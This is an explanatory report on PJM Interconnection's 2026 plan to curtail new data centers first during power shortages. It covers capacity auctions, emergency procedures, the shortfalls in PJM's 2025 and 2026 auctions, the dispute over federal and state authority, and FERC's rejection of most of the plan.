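# PJM's 2026 proposal to cut power to new data centers first in a shortage

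## How PJM secures enough power and who is cut when it runs short

On 13 August 2026 PJM Interconnection, the company that runs the largest electric grid in the United States, asked federal regulators to approve a new rule for power shortages. Large new users of electricity, mostly data centers, would lose power before other customers unless they had paired their demand with new supply. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of the plan on 9 October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) in the trade publication Utility Dive.

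### What PJM does and does not do

PJM directs power plants and power lines but owns none of them. Its operators decide from minute to minute which plants run and how much power they produce, so that supply matches demand and no line overloads. PJM also runs the wholesale markets where generators sell power.

PJM's territory covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., and is home to about 67 million people. Households there buy their electricity from a load-serving entity, the company responsible for their supply, rather than from PJM. The load-serving entity buys the electricity and bills the customer, while a local utility, called the electric distributor, delivers it over wires the utility owns. Often the same company does both, though in some states customers can choose a competing supplier. Data centers usually buy their electricity the same way.

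PJM has less control over a shortage than its size suggests, partly because it cannot build power plants. Its independent market monitor, the outside watchdog over its markets, filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM could turn away large loads the grid cannot reliably serve. FERC denied the complaint in March 2026. According to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*, the commissioners found that reliability standards oblige PJM to work out how much capacity the region needs and to identify any shortfall, but not to solve it. They added that they were rejecting the complaint as procedurally inadequate and that the issues behind it were very important.

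### Capacity, and how an auction buys it

Energy is the electricity that customers use, which suppliers sell by the megawatt-hour. Capacity is a commitment to be able to supply power, or to cut demand, when the grid needs it. PJM buys the two separately because a plant that sells little energy may still be needed to prevent a shortage. For example, a gas plant might run for only fifty hours a year, but those may be the hours when the region would otherwise run short. Without a capacity payment, its owner might well close it.

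A power plant may deliver much less than its nameplate capacity in the hours when a shortage is likely. Machines break, gas lines freeze, and the sun is down on a January morning when electric heaters are on. So PJM credits each resource with a smaller number of megawatts, its accredited capacity (formally unforced capacity, or UCAP). FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026), which concerned a separate PJM proposal to connect power plants faster, explains that adjusting for outages alone does not show when, and under what conditions, the power will be available. PJM therefore also uses effective load-carrying capability, which is based on how much a type of resource helps in the hours when a shortage is likely. Batteries that store more hours of power receive more credit because they can keep supplying it through a longer shortage. PJM told FERC that at least four battery projects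 seeking to connect to its grid would reach 250 megawatts of accredited capacity with four hours of storage, while 11 would reach it with ten hours.

PJM aims to have enough capacity that a lack of supply causes an outage no more than about once in ten years. This standard doesn't count outages caused by storms and fallen branches, which are most of the ones people remember. The reliability requirement is the amount of accredited capacity needed to meet the standard. PJM (2026) explains the calculation in its August filing with FERC. PJM multiplies its forecast of peak demand by the Forecast Pool Requirement, a factor that builds in the necessary reserves, and then subtracts the obligations of utilities that arrange their own capacity outside the auction. Because the formula uses forecast demand, a data center that PJM expects to open in two years raises the requirement now.

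PJM then runs a capacity auction for a delivery year, the twelve months starting on 1 June. The main auction is meant to take place three years ahead to leave time to build new capacity, but the two most recent ones were held less than two years ahead. Owners of plants, and firms that can get customers to cut demand, offer capacity at a price per megawatt per day, and PJM ranks the offers from cheapest to most expensive. PJM also draws the auction demand curve, under rules that FERC has approved, instead of taking bids from buyers. The curve slopes down, so the price per megawatt is high when the region is short of its requirement and falls as its surplus grows. The auction price is set where the offers meet the curve. Every seller whose offer is accepted gets that price, and load-serving entities pay the bill and pass it on to their customers.

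An invented region with round numbers makes this concrete. Its reliability requirement is 1,000 megawatts. The demand curve stays flat at a price cap of $300 per megawatt-day up to 1,000 megawatts, then falls in a straight line to zero at 1,100. Three owners make offers:

- 600 megawatts at $20
- 300 megawatts at $60
- 200 megawatts at $150

The first two offers add up to 900 megawatts, which is not enough. The third meets the curve at 1,050 megawatts, where the price has fallen to $150. So the auction buys 1,050 megawatts, slightly more than the requirement, and pays every accepted seller $150 per megawatt per day, or $157,500 a day in total.

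Suppose a data center raises the requirement by 200 megawatts and nobody builds anything. The curve moves 200 megawatts to the right, so the price stays at the cap up to 1,200 megawatts. Only 1,100 megawatts are on offer. The auction buys all of it at $300, ends 100 megawatts short, and costs $330,000 a day. If customers split the bill in proportion to their demand, the existing ones pay $275,000 a day, up from $157,500, for a less reliable grid, even though they use electricity just as they did before. Most of the political controversy over data centers in PJM comes from some version of this outcome.

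PJM's auctions have a price cap like the one in the example, as well as a price floor, and in April 2026 FERC accepted an extension of both. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026) describes the extension as a temporary measure against volatile prices while PJM considers a wider redesign of the market. PJM argued that prices within the limits would still give existing plants a reason to stay open, while protecting customers from paying more than necessary. That is a reasonable case for a cap when new plants take years to build and a higher price would mostly enrich the owners of old ones. But once the price hits the cap, it no longer reflects the size of the shortage, so a deficit of 100 megawatts produces the same price as one of 10,000. PJM's last two main auctions both reached the cap and still secured less capacity than required.

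If an auction falls short, an outage becomes likelier than once in ten years, though not certain. How much likelier depends on the weather, breakdowns and whether demand reaches the forecast. PJM can adjust its purchases in smaller auctions held closer to the delivery year. If the shortfall remains on the hottest or coldest day of the year, PJM's control room operators have to manage it.

### What operators do as supply tightens

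Operators always hold some generation in reserve, along with some customers who can cut their demand quickly, because a large power plant can fail without notice. If one failed with nothing in reserve, the imbalance could spread and bring down a much larger part of the grid. Most of the emergency procedure is therefore meant to protect reserves, and operators can start deliberate outages while some spare generation remains.

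PJM sorts its messages into advisories and alerts, which normally go out a day or more ahead, and warnings and actions, which go out in real time (*Manual 13: Emergency Operations*, 2026). The earliest is the Capacity Advisory, which PJM added in June 2026 and typically issues three to five days ahead, when available capacity is approaching expected demand plus reserves. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, explained the change by noting that shortages used to come with heat waves and cold snaps, but PJM now sees actual or forecast deficits at other times. An advisory lets PJM cancel planned maintenance and tell neighboring grids to expect fewer imports from PJM.

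PJM also declares Energy Emergency Alerts on a three-level scale set by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids. At level 1, the operator has committed all available resources and is concerned about maintaining its reserves. At level 2, it is using measures such as public appeals and emergency cuts by customers who have agreed to them. At level 3, it cannot maintain its minimum reserves. *Lesson 9 Emergency Procedures*, a set of PJM training slides, describes level 3 as the point when interruption of firm load, meaning customers who never agreed to be interrupted, is imminent or in progress.

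If power runs short on a given day, PJM works through ten numbered steps in roughly the following order. The alert levels come from both the manual and PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), a fact sheet about the August plan.

| Step | What happens | Who feels it | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PJM calls pre-emergency demand response | Customers with a contract to cut | 1 |
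| 2 | PJM calls emergency demand response and considers public appeals | Customers with a contract; others if they choose | 2 |
| 3 | PJM warns that its ten-minute reserves are too low | No customers | 2 |
| 4 | Plants run above their normal maximum; PJM buys emergency power | Generators, neighboring grids, some volunteers | 2 |
| 5 | PJM warns of a voltage reduction | Power stations, which trim their own use | 2 |
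| 6 | Utilities switch off non-essential load in their buildings | Utility offices | 2 or 3 |
| 7 | PJM calls on every resource at once, if events move too fast for the earlier steps | All generators and demand response | 2 |
| 8 | PJM warns of deliberate outages | No customers yet | 3 |
| 9 | Distributors lower the voltage, usually by 5% | Nearly everyone, slightly | 2 or 3 |
| 10 | Distributors cut off customers | Homes and businesses on the chosen circuits | 3 |

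Dispatchers can change the order of the steps or skip some, and PJM notes that some are unlikely to be needed in a given emergency. Several steps also start a period in which PJM measures whether plants that sold capacity, and so were paid to be available, are delivering.

The customers at the top of the table volunteer for demand response, which pays factories, stores and other users to consume less power when the grid is short. Firms called curtailment service providers sign them up and pass on PJM's instructions. When PJM calls for a cut during the hours their contract covers, they must comply. They get 30, 60 or 120 minutes' notice, and the cut lasts at least an hour. Data centers can also sell this service. PJM's August plan would have added a step before demand response for new data centers without new supply of their own.

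Voltage reduction, near the bottom, makes some equipment draw less power, and most people would not notice it. When PJM recently tested it, demand across the region fell by 0.7%. That can prevent some outages when supply falls just short of demand, but it will not cover a shortfall of several percent.

PJM then orders outages, which it calls a manual load dump. Before giving the order, it calculates which zones of its grid are short and by how much. Under its governing agreement, it may not order outages in one zone solely to make up for another zone's lack of capacity, so only the short zones cut power, each in proportion to its shortage. PJM tells each utility how many megawatts to cut, and the utility must cut at least that much within five minutes. The manual describes PJM's authority to give this order as "absolute".

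Utilities choose which customers lose power. Their plans must recognize as critical hospitals, police and fire stations, emergency call centers, wastewater plants, telecommunications, gas pipelines that feed power stations, and the supply to the grid's own equipment. PJM also wants utilities to consider limiting the number of customers affected and to rotate the outages where feasible, so that one neighborhood gets its power back as the next one loses it.

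Neither households nor data centers appear on that list. A data center with no demand response contract is firm load, like a house, and PJM's procedure does not cut one before the other. The advice about limiting the number of customers could be read as favoring cutting one 200-megawatt site over tens of thousands of homes. But it is only advice, and a utility whose plan relies on opening neighborhood circuits may never cut power to a data center that has its own connection to the high-voltage grid.

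One exception, also new in June 2026, applies to data centers with backup generators. Many data centers have them, usually diesel, but environmental permits restrict their use. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Department of Energy can issue an emergency order that allows them to run. PJM may request such an order when it expects to reach level 3. Once it has the order and has used up all generation and demand response, PJM tells the utilities how many megawatts of data center demand should move to backup power within 15 minutes, starting with sites in the zones that are short. This step comes before the voltage reduction and any outages, so data centers with generators already come off grid power before households do, but they keep running on their own fuel.

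### Which government decides

PJM decides how many megawatts to cut, and the utility chooses which customers lose power. This split follows the Federal Power Act, under which FERC governs wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission, while the states govern retail service, including what a utility charges its customers and the terms on which it serves them. In a December 2025 order on data centers that sit beside power plants, FERC affirmed that states keep "exclusive authority" over the terms of retail sales, retail rate design, the siting of generators and the mix of generation, according to Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

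Most questions fall clearly under either federal or state authority. FERC approves the rules of the capacity auction, which is wholesale, while a state commission approves what households pay, which is retail. A rule that cuts off some retail customers before others to protect the interstate grid involves both authorities, and careful drafting can't entirely change that. In its August filing, PJM described plans for cutting customers as traditionally a state matter, and proposed to tell distributors only how much to cut, leaving them and their states to decide whom to cut off. After the rejection, SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, described the issue as largely in the hands of the states.

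PJM filed the plan under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, the usual way for a utility to change its own rates and terms of service. PJM counts as a utility for this purpose. It must satisfy FERC that the change is just and reasonable and not unduly discriminatory or preferential. It asked for the rules to take effect on 12 October, 60 days after it filed.

"Just and reasonable" is a fairly lenient test. A proposal does not have to be the best one available, and FERC does not have to compare it with the alternatives that opponents prefer. In the June order on faster connections for power plants, FERC said that the perfect cannot be the enemy of the good. It accepted PJM's proposal even though opponents called the 250-megawatt threshold arbitrary and argued that ten projects a year were too few to matter.

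The other half of the test bars a utility from discriminating "unduly," which means treating customers in the same position differently without a good reason. A utility may still treat customers differently when they differ in a way that matters. For example, it can charge a factory less per unit than a house if the factory takes its power at high voltage and costs less to serve. PJM therefore had to show that a data center opening in late 2027 differs in some relevant way from an identical one that opened a year earlier.

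Section 206 of the same act covers complaints about existing rules and FERC's own investigations of them. An existing rule stands unless someone shows that it is unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory, which the market monitor's complaint failed to do. FERC can also make that finding itself. K&L Gates' *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* reports that in the December 2025 order, FERC found PJM's rules on data centers beside power plants unjust and unreasonable and directed PJM to write new ones.

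Under section 205, FERC has less room to redesign what a utility proposes. A federal appeals court held in *NRG Power Marketing v. FERC* (2017) that FERC may propose modifications in certain circumstances if the utility consents. PJM consented in advance. It told FERC that it would accept changes to any element of the August plan if they were consistent with the plan's overall aims, and that FERC could rule on each element separately.

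## 2024 to July 2026: data center growth and two auctions that fell short

For years, PJM had little growth to plan for. In 2021 it forecast that its summer peak, the highest demand of the season, would rise by 0.3% a year over the next decade. By January 2026 the forecast had risen to 3.6% a year, according to E&E News' *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand* (2026). At that rate the peak would grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 222 in 2036. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

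In its August 2026 filing, PJM cited a forecast that peak demand would rise by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of them. That forecast was already a year old, but PJM's January 2026 revision had lowered the 2030 peak by only 875 megawatts. The American Public Power Association attributed the lower near-term figures to stricter vetting of the data center projects that utilities ask PJM to count, and to new forecasts for the economy and electric vehicles. PJM also raised its forecast of average annual growth over 20 years from 2% to 2.4%.

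In July 2026, PJM board chair Paula Conboy wrote in the *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026) that demand from new large loads would grow by about 70 gigawatts by 2038, and that about 15 gigawatts of generation had retired since 2022.

Plants had been closing for much longer than that. About 54 gigawatts retired between 2011 and 2023, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), its inquiry into the first of the two failed auctions. The closures gave most people little reason to worry at the time, because new gas plants were replacing old coal plants, demand was flat, and the region had more capacity than it needed. By the time the forecasts jumped in 2024, PJM had little of that surplus left.

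### From $29 to the price cap

Capacity prices rose before any auction fell short. The price was $28.92 per megawatt-day for the 2024/2025 delivery year and $269.92 in the next auction, held in July 2024. The total value of the capacity sold rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. By some estimates, data centers added $9.33 billion of that (S&P Global, 2026). PJM had also changed how it accredits power plants, and it calculated that this and related rule changes reduced accredited supply by about 2,600 megawatts.

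Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint with FERC that December, arguing that the auction was producing unreasonable prices. The settlement set a price cap of about $325 per megawatt-day and a floor of about $175 for two auctions, and the 2026 extension applied both limits to two more. The cap varies slightly each year because PJM converts it using the accreditation of a reference power plant.

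Every main auction since then has hit the cap. The table uses figures from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The reserve margin is the percentage by which installed capacity, before any discount for outages and weather, exceeds the forecast peak.

| Auction | Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total value | Reserve margin | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2025/2026 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
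| July 2025 | 2026/2027 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| December 2025 | 2027/2028 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| July 2026 | 2028/2029 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The July 2025 auction barely met its target. It attracted nearly 2,700 megawatts from new plants and upgrades, while forecast peak demand rose by more than 5,400 megawatts, according to PJM's annual report.

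In its December 2025 auction, PJM bought 134,479 megawatts of accredited capacity. Even counting utilities that arrange their own supply, the region was 6,623 megawatts below its reliability requirement, the first such shortfall since the auctions began in 2007 (PJM 2025). PJM also gives the shortfall as 6,517 megawatts, which subtracts 106.5 megawatts of demand that customers had committed to cut when prices are high. The 14.9% reserve margin would also have missed the previous auction's lower target.

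PJM bought 138,318 megawatts of capacity in the July 2026 auction, and utilities outside the auction supplied another 10,864. The total was 6,831.3 megawatts short of the 156,013 required. At $325 per megawatt per day, the capacity bought in the auction cost about $45 million a day, or $16.4 billion over the year. PJM (2026) pointed out that customers will not pay the auction price for all of this capacity, because some load-serving entities own power plants or have already signed contracts at other prices.

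Some published accounts of these results are wrong. Carrier Management (2026) called July's shortfall the third in a row, but the 2026/2027 auction ended slightly above its target. *White House, Governors, and PJM Respond to Grid Capacity Shortfall* (Nasi and Wussow, 2026) put December's shortfall at 5.2% of the requirement, but 6,623 megawatts is about 4.3%. Some legal summaries give a shortfall of 60 gigawatts, roughly nine times the shortfall in either auction. PJM executives used that figure in February 2026 for how large the gap could become over the next decade without unprecedented action to support new plants (Bloomberg, *PJM Sees Major Power Shortfall Over Next Decade Amid Data Center Boom*, 2026).

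### What being short means

An auction shortfall leaves PJM with thinner reserves for the year, which makes outages more likely but not certain. The size of the reserves would matter little on an ordinary April day, but it could matter on a very hot afternoon. PJM's figures for 2028/2029 imply a peak of about 166,000 megawatts. The 14.7% margin it bought gives it about 190,000 megawatts of installed capacity, while the 20% target would give it about 199,000. If demand reached that peak while 26,000 megawatts were unavailable because plants had broken down or the wind had dropped, PJM would be roughly 2,000 megawatts short and would have to turn to its emergency procedures. With the target margin, it would have about 7,000 megawatts to spare.

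The risk of a shortage is also shifting toward winter, when solar panels contribute least. PJM expects its winter peak demand to grow by 2.7% a year over 20 years, faster than its summer peak.

### Why high prices brought so little new supply

The July 2026 auction price was eleven times the price for 2024/2025. High prices are meant to attract investment when supply is scarce, but new plants and upgrades provided only 525 megawatts, about 8% of the shortfall.

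PJM bought over 3,700 megawatts more than in December, mainly because it gave existing plants more credit and owners held back less of their capacity. The requirement rose by almost as much, 3,613 megawatts. About a third of that increase came from higher forecast demand. The rest came from the factor PJM uses to convert demand into a requirement, which rises when plants get more credit. Much of the apparent growth in both purchases and the requirement was therefore due to accounting changes, and the region's shortfall was about the same as before.

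New plants have been slow to arrive partly because PJM took years to let them connect. It has to study whether each project can join the grid safely, and it used to do this one project at a time, in order of application. Speculative proposals clogged the queue. Gas projects took an average of 7.4 years to go from application to connection agreement, according to a study cited in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator.

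PJM now studies projects in groups, gives priority to those that are ready, and expects to finish in one to two years. It argues that these studies are no longer the bottleneck. By August 2026, projects totaling 51 gigawatts had signed agreements to connect, but many were stalled or not being built, PJM said in remarks quoted in Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. Since 2020, developers have abandoned signed agreements for about 24 gigawatts, more than half of it gas. Permits were the reason for 29% of changes to construction schedules between 2023 and 2025.

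This account is convenient for PJM, which ran the old queue, but it is probably right about projects starting now. However, PJM acknowledges that a plant due to open by June 2027 would probably have applied between 2015 and 2021, so the old delays limited the supply offered in the December auction, which fell short.

A developer with a permit and a connection agreement still needs equipment. PJM found that the wait for gas turbines and the large transformers that go with them had grown from about 18 months to three to four years. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi, make most of the world's large turbines, and they have been cautious about expanding because earlier booms left them with too many factories. Costs have also risen. Lahvis and colleagues report that gas plants due to open in 2026 and 2027 cost at most $1,427 per kilowatt of capacity, while estimates for new ones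 had reached about $3,000 by early 2026.

PJM estimates that a gigawatt of new data center demand can appear within 12 to 18 months. The July 2026 auction took place only 23 months before its delivery year. A company that ordered a turbine on the day of the results would almost certainly not have had it running before the end of the year it was being paid to cover.

The auction also guarantees a price for just one year, while a power plant takes decades to pay off. Brattle, a consultancy, estimated that a new gas plant would need from under $200 to over $500 per megawatt-day from the capacity market on top of its other earnings, so $325 might or might not be enough. But investors who expected cheaper competitors to bring prices down later would want between $633 and $3,040 in the first year. Their worry about later years is reasonable, since the rules keep changing and the data centers may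 not come.

### Did the price cap cause the shortage?

PJM's inquiry lists the cap among the causes of the December shortfall. PJM had based the cap on outdated estimates of what a new plant costs, and some owners asked for more than it allowed. PJM also found that the cap gave some owners a reason to sell their capacity to neighboring regions that valued it more.

Still, removing the price cap would have added little capacity. Offers above the cap in December totaled about 810 megawatts, so accepting all of them would have left the region about 5,800 megawatts short. PJM also recalculated the July 2026 auction without the cap or floor. The price for most of the region would have risen to $554.72 and the total value to $29.7 billion, $13.3 billion more than the actual result, for 77 more megawatts.

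PJM points out that the simulation reuses offers that owners made knowing there was a cap, and they might have behaved differently without one. The simulation also leaves out plants that nobody proposed because the cap put investors off. So the cap explains very little of the two shortfalls, but opponents may be right that keeping it will make later shortfalls worse.

Supporters of keeping the price cap argue that most of the extra money from higher prices would go to the owners of existing plants. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, calculated that only 7% of a projected $163 billion in capacity payments through 2033 would go to new supply. Pennsylvania's government estimates that the cap will save customers $45 billion over its four auctions.

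### The argument over data centers

PJM's market monitor, a company called Monitoring Analytics, holds that PJM would not have had the tight supply or the high prices without the actual and forecast growth of data centers. To measure their effect, it reruns each auction without data center demand and compares the bills.

Utility Dive reported that, by this method, data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the July 2026 total. Over the last four auctions, their share was $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46%. The cap lowers these figures. In the December auction, large loads raised the bill by 65.5%, but the monitor calculated that they would have raised it by 283% without a cap.

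PJM also names data center growth as the main driver, but gives more weight to the problems with supply. The two accounts can be reconciled, since slow construction would have done little harm if demand had stayed flat, and faster construction might have kept up with the data centers. But they suggest different remedies. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, complained that PJM was "continuing to act like it's business as usual" about new data centers, while PJM's inquiry focused on getting more plants built.

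A more awkward question is whether all these data centers will exist. Of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion related to ones that nobody had built yet, according to Utility Dive. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026), written for factories that pay these bills, took the monitor's findings to mean that speculative forecasts had raised prices by 61%, against 4% for existing and committed data centers. (Its headline blames unbuilt data centers for $47 billion over three years, but that was the cost of all the capacity in three auctions. The monitor's figure for demand beyond existing data centers was $21.3 billion.)

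Forecasts can also count the same data center more than once. *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* (Data Center Frontier, 2026) describes how a developer looking for the quickest connection may approach several utilities, so that more than one includes the project in its plans. PJM has since tightened its forecasting to separate committed projects from speculative ones. In October 2025, Utility Dive reported, PJM staff also suggested requiring large customers to post financial security for the capacity they planned to buy, which would make speculative projects more expensive to propose.

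The forecasts' record so far is mixed. PJM compared the large-load additions it had predicted for summer 2025 with what happened. Demand was 14% above the forecast in the Chicago area and 12% above it in Dominion's territory, mostly in Virginia, where data centers are most concentrated. Demand was 12% below the forecast in one New Jersey zone, and in three other zones the predicted additions never appeared.

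The shortfall is small compared with total demand, so a small error in the demand forecast can change it substantially. If PJM has overestimated the 2028/2029 peak by about 7,300 megawatts, a little over 4%, the July 2026 shortfall disappears and customers will have paid scarcity prices without a shortage. An underestimate of the same size would double the shortfall.

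## August 2025 to July 2026: the earlier versions of the plan

On 8 August 2025, four months before the first auction that fell short, PJM's board opened a Critical Issue Fast Path to find new rules for data centers. In this accelerated consultation, PJM staff, member companies and outside groups submit competing proposals. Members vote on the proposals, but the votes are advisory and the board decides what to file with FERC. Over the next year, members voted on two rounds of proposals for handling data centers in a shortage and rejected them all.

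### Non-capacity-backed load

PJM staff presented their first idea, called non-capacity-backed load, at a workshop on 18 August. It covered new users of 50 megawatts or more. These customers would not have to buy capacity, but they would lose power before other large customers in an emergency, according to Energy Central's *PJM Interconnection's "Non-Capacity-Backed Load" (NCBL) Plan Panned, PJM Revises Sept. 15 (UPDATED)*.

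The invented region from earlier, where a new 200-megawatt data center doubled the capacity price from $150 to $300, shows the appeal. If the data center were non-capacity-backed, PJM would leave its demand out of the auction and the price would stay at $150. Existing customers would pay what they paid before, and the data center would run whenever the region had power to spare.

Companies that sell power had reason to dislike the idea, because the region would be just as short of supply but the price would no longer reflect the shortage. One organization wrote, in the unsigned comments that open PJM's *Critical Issue Fast Path*, a collection of responses to the workshop, that the main purpose appeared to be price suppression, which would harm investors in new supply. The objection is fair in principle, but even the capped price of the July 2026 auction attracted very little new supply, so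 the concept would probably not have deterred much in the short run.

Other critics challenged the plan's legal basis. One commenter saw no authority for PJM to require any customer to connect without capacity. Another objected to imposing burdens on customers "based solely on their size and when they showed up." The Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, argued that PJM was exceeding its jurisdiction. Exelon, which owns several large utilities in the region, argued that national reliability standards do not let a grid operator plan routine cuts for one class of customer as a substitute for adequate supply. Fourteen months later, FERC rejected most of the final plan on similar grounds of authority and discrimination.

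The market monitor doubted that data centers would accept the bargain, because they want power 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes without it a year. Backup generators could cover a longer cut, but one commenter asked whether such a cut would count as an emergency under air permits, so that the generators could run. The same commenter saw many advantages in the concept, but warned that some distributors have no control room staffed around the clock to carry out PJM's orders.

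PJM published a revision on 15 September. PJM would still calculate how much non-capacity-backed load the region needed, but it would divide the total among distributors and load-serving entities, which would choose the customers. A data center could reduce or avoid its share by bringing its own generation or joining demand response. It would still pay for transmission, and having its power cut would not lower those charges, because PJM would add the cut demand back when calculating them.

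This division of labor partly addressed the complaint about jurisdiction, because PJM would no longer choose among retail customers. But a new data center would still lose power before an identical older one, so the complaint about discrimination remained.

PJM then withdrew the concept. It turned instead to a separate queue for connecting power plants and new rules for price-responsive demand, meaning customers who commit to using less power when prices are high, according to RTO Insider's *Enchanted Rock* news page. Members voted on 12 proposals on 19 November. None won the two-thirds support it needed, according to *PJM Stakeholders Reject All 12 Data Center Proposals*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

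### The board revives the idea

In December 2025, while the board was deciding what to do, the capacity auction fell short for the first time and FERC issued its order on data centers beside power plants. These data centers can get much of their power from the plant but may still draw on the grid, and PJM had no clear rules for what service they should buy. FERC required three new types of transmission service for them. According to *PJM Bulletin*, a newsletter from the trade group Advanced Energy United, FERC upheld the order in June 2026 but exempted some industrial plants that produce their own heat and power. PJM has proposed to have the new services fully in place by June 2029.

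In the December order, FERC also asked PJM how it would improve its forecasts, make more use of flexible demand and respond to acute supply shortages. In its reply, PJM (2026) referred FERC to a letter its board had issued on 16 January.

In that letter the board revived early cuts for data centers under the name "connect and manage." New large loads could connect without waiting for new supply, but those that did not bring new generation would have to cut their demand or switch to backup generators before PJM called on demand response. The board expected these cuts to be rare and short. It credited two similar frameworks, one from a group of state legislators and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the other from the region's consumer advocates.

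The board put data centers ahead of demand response in the order of cuts to encourage them to bring new supply and to protect demand response, which pays customers for cuts that PJM rarely needs. If data centers caused shortages every summer, a factory that had signed up for a few hours of cuts might face many more and quit the program.

Under connect and manage, unlike non-capacity-backed load, the new data centers would stay in the capacity auction and pay for capacity. In the invented region, leaving out the data center lowered the price because there was enough supply for everyone else. The board expected PJM to be short of supply even without the new data centers, so the price would stay at the top of the demand curve either way. Leaving them out would then only shift their share of the bill to existing customers. The market monitor's finding that unbuilt data centers had added billions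 of dollars to the cost of the December auction casts some doubt on this, since it suggests that leaving them out could have saved other customers a good deal.

For data centers, this was worse than PJM's August offer, because they would pay for capacity and still lose power first. The board declined to create a queue for new demand, so they would at least avoid a wait. The board acknowledged that it could not order individual retail customers to cut their demand. It planned to tell utilities how large a cut they might have to make, and wanted the rules in place by the end of 2026.

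On the same day, the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and the governors of all 13 PJM states issued a joint Statement of Principles. PJM's *Board Decision on Price Collar for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 Capacity Auctions* (2026) treats the statement as feedback rather than an instruction, and cites the statement's support for the extension of auction price limits that FERC approved in April. The council, the governors and FERC's chair, Laura Swett, pressed PJM to begin the backstop purchase in September. PJM and nearly all of its members had preferred to allow six months for private contracts, then buy only what was still needed.

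In March 2026, large American cloud and AI companies promised in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge to build, bring or buy the new generation their data centers need. They also promised to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for the power and equipment brought online for them "whether they use the electricity or not." These promises mostly concern money. The companies agreed to coordinate with grid operators to support reliability, but the passages that PJM (2026) quoted in June don't commit them to lose power before anyone else. PJM treated the pledge as voluntary and looked to states and utilities to turn it into rates.

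### The market monitor's alternative

In the complaint that FERC denied in March, the market monitor argued that PJM could make data centers wait until there was enough supply to serve them reliably. PJM's board, however, refused in January to restrict new connections and rejected approaches that would "limit or eliminate" data center growth.

The monitor then offered a compromise in Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed Limited Curtailment Alternative V2* (2026). Load-serving entities would have to make each new data center either sign a contract with a new power plant or buy new capacity through a special auction. A data center still waiting for its new supply could connect if it agreed to early cuts, but only for three years. It would pay the full price of capacity during that time and receive nothing for being cut. The rule would cover every data center that was not running on 1 June 2026.

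The proposal also handled the problem of authority differently. PJM already reaches retail customers in demand response through curtailment service providers, and the monitor wanted "curtailment coordinators" to do the same for data centers. PJM would instruct the coordinator, the coordinator would instruct each data center, and either could face penalties if the cut did not happen. The monitor pointed out that the Supreme Court had recognized FERC's authority over wholesale demand response in *EPSA v. FERC* (2016).

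Unlike demand response customers, who volunteer and get paid, data centers under the monitor's plan would have to accept cuts as a condition of service. An order to a utility to cut 200 megawatts does not guarantee that the cut falls on the data centers that failed to bring new supply. The coordinators would have solved this problem by letting PJM check each site.

### PJM staff retreat in June

On 25 March members voted 68 to 1, with two abstentions, to begin work on connect and manage, according to a voting report from PJM (2026). In May the board combined this work with the consultation on the backstop purchase because each affected the other. Buying more new supply would reduce the amount of demand PJM needed to cut.

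Until mid-June, PJM staff favored mandatory cuts. Under that plan, PJM would work out how much new demand was not matched by new supply and assign each utility a share. On 18 June, the day before other groups had to submit their final proposals, staff dropped the requirement. PJM would instead publish a registry of large loads, showing their size, their location and whether they had brought new capacity. States could use the registry to write their own rules on whom to cut first, and utilities could choose to take part in early cuts.

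PJM staff explained that several members had questioned PJM's authority and that a long court fight could delay the whole plan. They acknowledged that households might bear a disproportionate share of the costs and outages if states did not act.

Sotkiewicz (2026), of the consultancy E-Cubed Policy Associates, welcomed the change because it put PJM on much firmer legal ground. Most of the states did not welcome it, and in a letter of 24 June the PJM Governors' Collaborative (2026) urged PJM to restore mandatory cuts across the region. The governors argued that if a threatened lawsuit could make PJM abandon a policy it had called essential, anyone could get their way by threatening to sue.

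The Organization of PJM States (OPSI), which represents state utility regulators, made the more practical argument that PJM was asking up to 14 jurisdictions to write separate rules for a grid they share. OPSI (2026) warned that data centers might locate in the states where they were least likely to lose power and had the fewest obligations to bring new supply. A state with strict rules could then lose the investment and still share in the shortage. Regulators in Virginia and West Virginia abstained from the statement. The Virginia commission also wrote to PJM's board jointly with the Data Center Coalition, although the governors' letter lists Virginia among its signatories.

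The market monitor disliked both versions. It thought the mandatory one had never clearly tied power cuts to a data center's failure to bring capacity, and the new one shifted the problem to the states.

On the same day that PJM staff retreated, FERC ordered every regional grid operator it regulates to show that its rules deal adequately with large loads or to propose changes. It issued the order under section 206, according to the law firm Blank Rome (2026). FERC found that PJM's rules lacked clear definitions and procedures for such customers, and gave PJM 30 days to report on how it would secure enough generation for them. PJM gave its main answer in November, which covered how large loads connect to the transmission system, not who loses power in a shortage.

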